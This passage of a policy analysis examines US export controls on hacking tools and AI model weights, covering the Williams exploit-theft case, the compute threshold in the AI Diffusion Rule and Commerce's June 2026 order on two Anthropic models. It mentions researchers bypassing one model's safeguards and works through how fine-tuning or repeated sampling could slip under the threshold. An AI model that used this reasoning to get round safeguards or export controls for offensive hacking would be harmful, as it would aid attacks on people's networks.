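Some evidence suggests that being listed harms a company. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* reports that US investors bought the company in 2025 and that NSO wanted to enter the US market. Experts and critics believed its latest transparency report was part of a campaign to get off the list. NSO would have little reason to campaign against a harmless restriction, but this does not show that the listing prevented any particular abuse. The transparency report omitted how many customers NSO had rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over human rights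 abuses, so its customer checks are hard to assess.

According to BIS, a committee of officials from several departments adds companies to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. To add a company, it needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A company can therefore remain unlisted long after journalists have reported on it. Masnick and Cushing, in *entity list*, describe lawmakers' September 2026 request that Commerce list Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had investigated over hacking for hire more than two years earlier. India is outside Group D, so ACE's recipient classes alone would not stop a sale to an Indian private firm. But an American seller that had read such reporting about a customer might already have reason to know how the customer would use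 a hacking platform.

### The Peter Williams case

Peter Williams sold American hacking tools to a Russian broker without any customer check. An Australian, he had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency and later became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits and other hacking tools only to the US government and its allies, so it was already more selective about its customers than ACE requires.

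Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes how Williams took and sold the code. In April 2022, he contacted the broker Operation Zero under the name "John Taylor" and agreed to sell a first exploit for about $240,000. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network isolated from the internet, but Williams had access to it. He copied code onto a portable hard drive, moved it to a personal computer and removed information that could identify him or the company. One contract, from December 2023, promised him $2 million, and some sales included follow-on support.

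In October 2024, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its software, and it had Williams oversee the employee who ran the internal inquiry. Williams sold another tool in June 2025, when he already knew that the FBI was investigating. He later admitted to the FBI that he had made the sales, and estimated that Trenchant lost about $35 million from at least two of the tools.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). He had sold at least eight exploit components to a broker whose clients included the Russian government, under contracts worth up to $4 million. The case does not directly test ACE, because he was convicted of theft, not an export offense, and because the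 cyber entries do not cover exploits.

Even if the components had been cybersecurity items, ACE would not have covered the sales, because Russia is in both Country Groups D:1 and D:5 and the broker was not a favored user. Williams had no intention of applying for a license anyway. Customer checks do not stop an employee who can copy files, and controls on model weights would have the same weakness. Screening staff by nationality would not have helped either, since Williams is from Australia, a close ally.

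Trenchant also could not control where the tools went next. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury Department, Operation Zero resold them to "at least one unauthorized user". According to Zetter Zero Day, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, yet he went on to sell at least one more tool.

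Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates on February 24, 2026, the day of the sentencing. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that this was the first enforcement action under a law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions also covered Special Technology Services, a United Arab Emirates firm that the US government says Zelenyuk controls. ACE's ownership test covers only government ownership, so until Treasury named the firm, an American seller that checked only ACE's recipient classes could have treated it as an ordinary private buyer.

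## Training compute as the test for controlling model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule was the first US export control written for model weights, but exporters never had to comply with it. BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, and gave exporters until May 15 to prepare. That May, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody knows how the control would have worked in practice, but the rule's text details how regulators would have used training compute to decide which weights to control. What developers have since disclosed about their models gives some idea of how well that test would have worked.

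### What entry 4E091 covered

BIS built the control around weights because they are the hardest part of a model for outsiders to replace. A model's design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights, but producing weights for the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. BIS warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain permanent access to everything the model can do. Its fears included the use of weights to build AI agents that could carry out advanced cyberattacks.

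Entry 4E091 covered the weights of any unpublished model whose training took 10^26 or more operations. Exporting them required a license for every destination, even Canada. BIS chose this threshold partly because weights from smaller training runs were already on servers around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, starting at about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities much easier. The control also covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR.

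The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an application programming interface (API), where customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep that access while the weights stayed in secure places. This fits BIS's older position that running software on a US server for foreign users is not an export. Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the position holds only if those users cannot download the software and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The rule left a large gap for hacking, because a foreign user without the weights could still ask the model for exploits.

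### Counting to 10^26

BIS explained how to count training operations using a model with a single layer of N learned parameters. Passing one piece of training data forward through the layer takes 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations for each piece of data, and 6ND for a data set of D pieces.

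The same formula gives a rough count for a large language model. A company that trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) would use about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. With 34 trillion tokens, it would use 1.02 × 10^26 and would need a license or an exception to send the weights abroad. Later training such as fine-tuning counts toward the total, but collecting and selecting the data does not.

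BIS also counted some of the compute behind training data generated by another model. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. When several unpublished models supplied the data, only the one with the most training compute counted.

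This note could change whether 4E091 covered a model's weights. Suppose the company did 15 percent of its 9 × 10^25 operations on text from its own earlier, unpublished model, which had taken 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Adding the earlier model's operations would bring the total to at least 1.2 × 10^26, and 4E091 would cover the new weights. If the share were 8 percent, the company would not add those operations, and the weights would not be covered. A developer applying the rule therefore needed records of where its training data came from as well as a count of its operations.

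### Open models and a floor that could only rise

4E091 did not cover published weights, which are generally outside the EAR. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and it knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations.

A company can train an open model further and keep the result private. BIS left such models uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded an allowance. The rule's preamble put this allowance at 2 × 10^25 operations, but the list entry set it at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was larger.

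Another exclusion exempted some closed models from the control because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. But the exclusion compared training compute rather than abilities. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a broad set of benchmarks.

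Suppose published methods would need 3 × 10^26 operations to do that. A developer with better, secret methods could train a far stronger model with 2 × 10^26 operations and need no license under the entry. BIS knew such methods existed, because it explained elsewhere in the same document that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same computation.

The floor rose whenever someone published a better model, but BIS specified that it should not fall as training methods improved, to give exporters certainty. Because the comparison used an average of general benchmarks, a strong open model could have freed a closed model from control even if the closed model was much better at hacking.

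### Headquarters as the recipient test

Training compute determined which weights needed a license, but exemptions depended largely on where the recipient was headquartered. License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) covered companies whose headquarters, and whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in the United States or one of 18 listed partners. The partners were mostly in Western Europe, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. An eligible company could receive weights anywhere except in Macau or a D:5 country if it stored them in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. For companies based elsewhere, BIS would review license applications under a presumption of denial.

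License Exception AIA, which covered model weights, produced sharply different results from License Exception ACE. A private Polish company can receive a hacking platform under ACE, but it would probably have been refused the weights because Poland was not on the AIA list. A Chinese company's German subsidiary can also receive the platform under ACE if it is not acting for the state, but AIA excluded it because of its parent. A French company's office in Vietnam could have received the weights under AIA on the same terms as its Paris office, but under ACE it can receive the platform for general use only if it belongs to a favored class such as banking.

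Eligibility for AIA depended on national ties and storage security. AIA did not distinguish between governments and private buyers, and it had no special class for banks or hospitals. Its criteria are a reasonable way to reduce the risk that someone will divert or steal a file, but they do little to address whether the recipient will use the model to attack other people's networks. ACE, by contrast, bars known unauthorized use but sets no conditions on how the recipient stores the tool.

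BIS also did not require a license for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the listed countries. An American developer could therefore have given a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff in California access to the weights without a license, as ACE allows for a hacking platform's source code.

### The chip rule that removed it

BIS deleted 4E091 on November 19, 2026, 18 months after dropping its plans to enforce it. In the notice, BIS stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule was mainly meant to stop companies from countries of concern from renting, in third countries, the computing power they could not import.

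According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. In January 2025, the main control on advanced chips began at 4,800 TPP, so the new limit equals 2,500 chips at that threshold, or fewer chips with a higher TPP.

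This requirement also combines a threshold with a recipient test, and it adds a test of purpose. It does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. BIS will judge license applications case by case. The requirement can also arise after delivery, if a data center that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving a covered company above the limit.

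Such a threshold gives customers a reason to split their purchases. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centers, which share work and data as a single system. But as Morrison Foerster describes the rule, a Chinese company that rented 10,000,000 TPP from each of two unconnected operators would seem to stay below the limit at both.

Removing 4E091 left the control list without an entry written for model weights. Commerce had already used other powers to control two Anthropic models in June 2026, while 4E091 was still formally in the regulations.

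### Why a regulator would choose compute

A compute threshold has advantages over the cybersecurity entries. A developer can't know before training how well a model will hack, but it does decide how much computation to use, so it can know months ahead whether the finished weights will need a license. That leaves time to plan where to store them and which foreign offices may hold them.

The compute threshold is also harder to argue about than "specially designed", the phrase that mostly determines a general-purpose model's status under 4D004. The developer's intentions did not matter under 4E091. The entry covered a model that took, for example, 2 × 10^26 operations to train, unless the developer published the weights or the open-model floor had risen to that level.

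The cost of large training runs keeps the number of affected companies small. A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^22 operations can tell immediately that the rule does not apply to it. BIS also had evidence that models improve with more parameters, data and computation. It described compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and committed to considering better measures as they appeared. But the relationship it relied on holds for "a fixed model architecture", and developers keep changing their architectures and methods.

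A developer can measure its training compute more easily than the government can. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a simulator to estimate what someone could train by connecting many small sites, each below the size that a proposed monitoring system would cover. It finds that 101 such sites could match the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, and 625 could match that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. This is a serious problem for an agreement meant to prevent secret training, but it matters less for an export rule aimed at known American companies, because they keep records that BIS can demand.

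### Capable models below the line

Several well-known models fall below 10^26. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists the following figures. The two for OpenAI's models are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and the others come from the developers.

| Model | Training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 percent |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 percent |
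| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 percent |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66 percent |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, 4E091 would have missed it, unless data from other models pushed the total over the line.

Stronger evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many had used far less compute, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure also covers the later stages of training, as backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

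BIS designed the rule to cover frontier models, and it expected 10^26 operations to mark the start of the next, more dangerous generation. Within two years, a leading developer was advancing the frontier with models trained below that threshold, which undermines the rule.

The disclosure is limited as evidence about hacking because Anthropic said "most" and did not name the models. In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. He reasoned that if Fable 5.0 had used 3 × 10^26 and newer methods were about three times as efficient, matching it would still take about 10^26 operations. On those assumptions, the threshold would have only just covered the strongest models.

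Anthropic's figures may also differ from what BIS would have counted under 4E091. McCandlish was describing individual training runs, but BIS would sometimes have added the computation behind a model that supplied training data. If Anthropic trained some of its smaller models heavily on a larger model's output, 4E091 might have covered them after all.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed number

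Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The paper places models and benchmarks on a single scale so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

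At that rate, the number of operations needed after *t* years is 10^26 divided by 6^*t*. The table also shows the result if the true rate were only threefold a year.

| Years after the rule | Operations needed at sixfold gains | Operations needed at threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

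If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of ten about every 15 months. After two years, a developer could reach the level that had needed 10^26 operations with less computation than DeepSeek-V3 took. Even if efficiency only triples each year, the developer would need about half the computation that GPT-4 took.

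A data center at the November 2026 chip rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, using 16-bit arithmetic and running at 40 percent of its peak speed, performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. It would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 108 days to perform 2.8 × 10^24.

These calculations assume that hacking ability follows the general trend. The estimate from Ho and colleagues covers a wide range of benchmarks, but progress in hacking could be faster or slower. Companies also keep some of the best methods secret, so some developers may not get the full sixfold gain.

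How much the drift matters depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is to keep the newest models from spreading for a year or so, a fixed threshold can work as long as leading developers keep spending more on training. BIS had roughly this aim, and it expected controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier to be ineffective. If the aim is to control a particular ability, such as breaking into a hardened company network, a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. A model that can do this remains dangerous after better ones appear, at least until defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits.

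AI companies are also discussing pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure would reflect efficiency gains, because a more efficient method lowers the loss without more computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on it. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving problems. Two copies of a model would have the same pretraining loss even if the developer had later trained one of them to write exploits.

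### Distillation, fine-tuning and computation at run time

A small training run can also produce a capable model without improved methods. Debates about *Training Compute Thresholds* often return to four techniques, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified and *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computation when running the model.

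Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model can keep much of the stronger one's ability, so its own training compute is a poor measure of what it can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the technique as separating a model's abilities in use from the original training run. BIS's note on generated data partly addressed this problem because it could add the stronger model's training to the total, but only above the 10 percent line and only if the developer did not publish the data.

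Specialized fine-tuning is a bigger problem for a cyber control. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and uses another 1 percent, or 4 × 10^23, to teach it to write exploits that evade antivirus products. Under 4E091, the allowance for extra training was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations, more than 60 times what the company used. It could have kept the new weights private and sold them to any buyer abroad without needing a license under that entry.

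If weights count as software, the same model would probably fall under 4D004, which applies however little computation a modification takes.

Computation at run time can also substitute for training. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one. *Beyond Training* gives an illustrative, unmeasured example in which an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. It finds that none of the threshold regimes it examined imposes a duty based on run-time computation.

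Repeated attempts work unusually well in hacking because an attacker can often see at once whether an exploit has worked. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts on a target, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. In practice, the chance may be lower because failures may share a cause and may alert the defenders. An attacker who holds the weights can avoid alerting them by practicing on a private copy of the target's software.

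*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore recommends including run-time computation in any measure of a model's performance. That would be difficult in an export rule for weights, because the developer knows how much computation it used for training but not how much the recipient will use to run the model. A company with a large data center can get better results from the same weights than a small consultancy can. To that extent, the danger of an export depends on the recipient's resources, which 4E091 did not measure. The chip controls limit those resources separately.

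### A threshold as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept much of this criticism and still use a threshold as a first filter to identify a few models for closer examination, revising it as training methods change. *Beyond Training* cites a detailed proposal for defining, measuring and updating the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, though that proposal leaves run-time computation as an open problem. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is weaker against thresholds that regulators update regularly.

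Updating the compute threshold regularly would still be demanding. To keep covering models of the same ability, BIS would have to divide the threshold by about six every year. BIS took 18 months to formally remove 4E091 after deciding not to enforce it, and at that sixfold annual rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 15 in the same period. BIS could relax the rule immediately by not enforcing it, but tightening it for all exporters would normally require a new regulation.

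A lower threshold would also cover more models that are harmless. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, the updated threshold would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4 took 7.5 times that much computation because its developer used older methods, so an unpublished model of the same age and quality would need a license despite being much weaker than the models that worried BIS. The exclusion based on open models would exempt many such models, but it could also exempt efficient and dangerous ones.

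A first filter based on training compute works best against this kind of overreach, because a second stage of review can clear a large model that proves poor at hacking. But a developer with an excellent hacking model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, too few to trigger the filter, would have no reason to submit it. A regulator concerned about hacking would therefore need another way to bring that model under review, such as tests of its cyber abilities.

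## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department controlled two AI models by naming them, without a compute threshold or a published test of cyber abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person received or used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. He then exempted a list of approved organizations for Mythos 5, and withdrew the requirement 18 days after imposing it.

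### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a license. The EAR do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so a Canadian engineer in California could use Fable 5 under the letter with a green card but not with a work visa.

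The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The practical reason is still believable, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

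Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports this account alongside Anthropic's claim that the bypass was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models could not find. Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, several weaker models could reproduce the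 findings. The tests covered the cases in Amazon's report, so they do not show what else the method might have unlocked.

Officials may also have worried about Anthropic's partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecom provider. Concern about one partner would have justified a letter covering that partner, but not one covering every foreign person.

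In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply the model to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

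The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one the company had considered safe enough for the public.

The third letter, dated June 30, removed the license requirement for both models. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick relied on a new evaluation of the diversion risk and on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

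Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases.

The government kept some influence over the models after the license requirement ended. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. It was also still consulting the government about which other American and foreign partners should get Mythos 5.

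### The two legal grounds

Lutnick based the first letter on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1).

Under section 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. The order's breadth is harder to justify, because it also covered civilians in other countries, such as nurses in Norway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

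The government could answer that diversion usually involves an intermediary. A Russian service would not open an account in its own name, so a license requirement for Russia alone would achieve little. This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the listed countries but a weak argument for selecting people by nationality, since an intermediary could just as easily be American.

BIS normally uses such letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented and says that BIS's earlier letters to chip companies concerned exports to particular Chinese counterparties.

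The statutory provision lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It does not depend on a list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order better. But in a letter of June 18, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members pointed to a neighboring paragraph of the statute, which they read as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had complied and, if not, what authority it had to bypass the process.

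Commerce also had to treat the models as items subject to the EAR. To count as technology, they had to be information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the first letter did not identify such an item.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have avoided export controls through the EAR's exclusion for published software, because so many people used Fable 5. This argument looks weak because the exclusion applies only if the public is free to redistribute the software, and Anthropic's customers never had a copy.

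Harvard Law Review also considers whether the Treasury Department's sanctions powers would have been a better basis. Those powers can cover services, and Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, which let Commerce act in a single evening.

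### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The main legal dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign customer uses a model on its servers. The customer sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on computers that Anthropic controls.

BIS had dealt with similar arrangements before. In January 2009, it advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on these two advisory opinions, and a third from 2011, for the view that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letters.

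The AI Diffusion Rule is further evidence against the order, because BIS left API access unrestricted even in the one rule it designed for advanced models.

#### What counts as a release

For foreign people in the United States, the dispute depends on what counts as a "release" of technology or source code, because there is no deemed export without one. In a 2016 rule cited by Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

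Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code, and Harvard Law Review concludes that treating an answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". If that is right, Commerce had no authority under the deemed export rule to stop a French student in Boston from using Fable 5. The rule doesn't cover a student in Paris, so the government would have to show in her case that Anthropic had sent or taken the model abroad.

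The order is easier to defend as applied to people who can access the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release of technology. On this narrower reading, the order would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers. Rozenshtein warns that it might also have kept away some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

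#### The government's likely arguments

No court heard the government's defense, but commentators have suggested it might have argued, among other things, that access amounts to release because a rival could use it for distillation. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this risk because it has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way.

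Harvard Law Review replies by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from compiled object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a hosted model one.

The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because distillation may be more practical than reconstructing source code. A stronger reply is that distillation takes a massive number of requests, so a customer who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet has not received the model in any sense. The government could have addressed distillation by restricting bulk use by customers of any nationality.

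The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter required a license for the models and did not mention particular answers. Nearly all the questions that hundreds of millions of people ask a general-purpose model are unrelated to hacking.

Rozenshtein explains that to justify the whole order on this basis, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The legal case therefore depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Anthropic reports that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the argument was already weak on June 12.

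Reddie notes that people abroad can use a hosted model's abilities without the technology leaving the country, and that a foreign attacker may not care whether he has the technology itself or only the use of it. This is a good policy reason for Congress to regulate remote access, but it does not show that Congress has already done so.

### A bill in the Senate and a lawsuit without a ruling

U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the transactions that Commerce can control under the 2018 Act. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, five months before the order, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, which lists passage by the Senate as pending. The Senate sent the bill to its banking committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces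 Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, states that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access".

The House bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The user does not have to be abroad. A foreign student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia would count, so the bill could avoid the dispute about "release" for users both inside and outside the country.

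Commerce would have to inform congressional committees about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their possible economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. The bill also lets Commerce decide which recipients to restrict, so it could use the new power for a rule like ACE or for another order covering every foreign person.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power in June. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because members of Congress sometimes vote to confirm a power they think an agency may already have, and a bill that only one chamber has passed does not change the law.

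A court could have answered the question in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a litigation technology startup with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the sanctions statute protects. That argument was less promising, because Lutnick had not relied on the sanctions statute.

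Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on whether remote use is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can still send a similar letter, and another developer would have no judgment to cite against it.

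BIS's November 2026 chip rule did not settle the matter either. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows the older position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. BIS would have had less need to regulate remote use through the chips if it had been confident that such use was itself an export.

### The order compared with License Exception ACE

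Officials worried about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for the same reason they worry about hacking platforms, but the tests Commerce used to decide who could have the models were very different from its tests for hacking platforms.

| | License Exception ACE | June 12 letter | June 26 letter, for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Treatment depends on the country group | All foreign countries alike | All foreign countries alike, except for listed organizations |
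| Deemed exports | Allowed for private employees, except nationals of E:1 and E:2 countries | License for every foreign person, including Anthropic's staff | Allowed for foreign employees of Anthropic and listed organizations |
| Defenders | Provisions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response | No provision | Only if on the list |
| Allies | Governments and firms outside Groups D and E are eligible | License | License, unless on the list |
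| Published criteria | Yes, in the regulations | None | None for joining the list |
| Notice | More than four months between publication and effect | Immediate effect | List could change at any time |

On June 12, Commerce decided whom to bar by nationality alone, except that it exempted permanent residents. A private bank in Kazakhstan could receive a commercial hacking platform without a license that day, but a British safety researcher on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco could not use Fable 5. Exporters do not need a license to send a 4D004 hacking tool to Canada, yet Legion's Canadian employees could not ask Fable 5 a question about a contract.

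Commerce's order also restricted more kinds of activity than ACE covers. A firm that runs a penetration-testing platform on a US server for a foreign client does not need ACE, because BIS does not consider that an export. But the order required a license for the same kind of hosted use.

Unlike ACE, the June 12 letter did not take intended use into account. Anthropic needed a license to provide the models to a hospital in Lyon that wanted to repair its own servers, just as it did for a criminal group that wanted to break into them. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. ACE's provisions for disclosure and response would have helped some of them, but not those doing general research with no particular flaw to fix.

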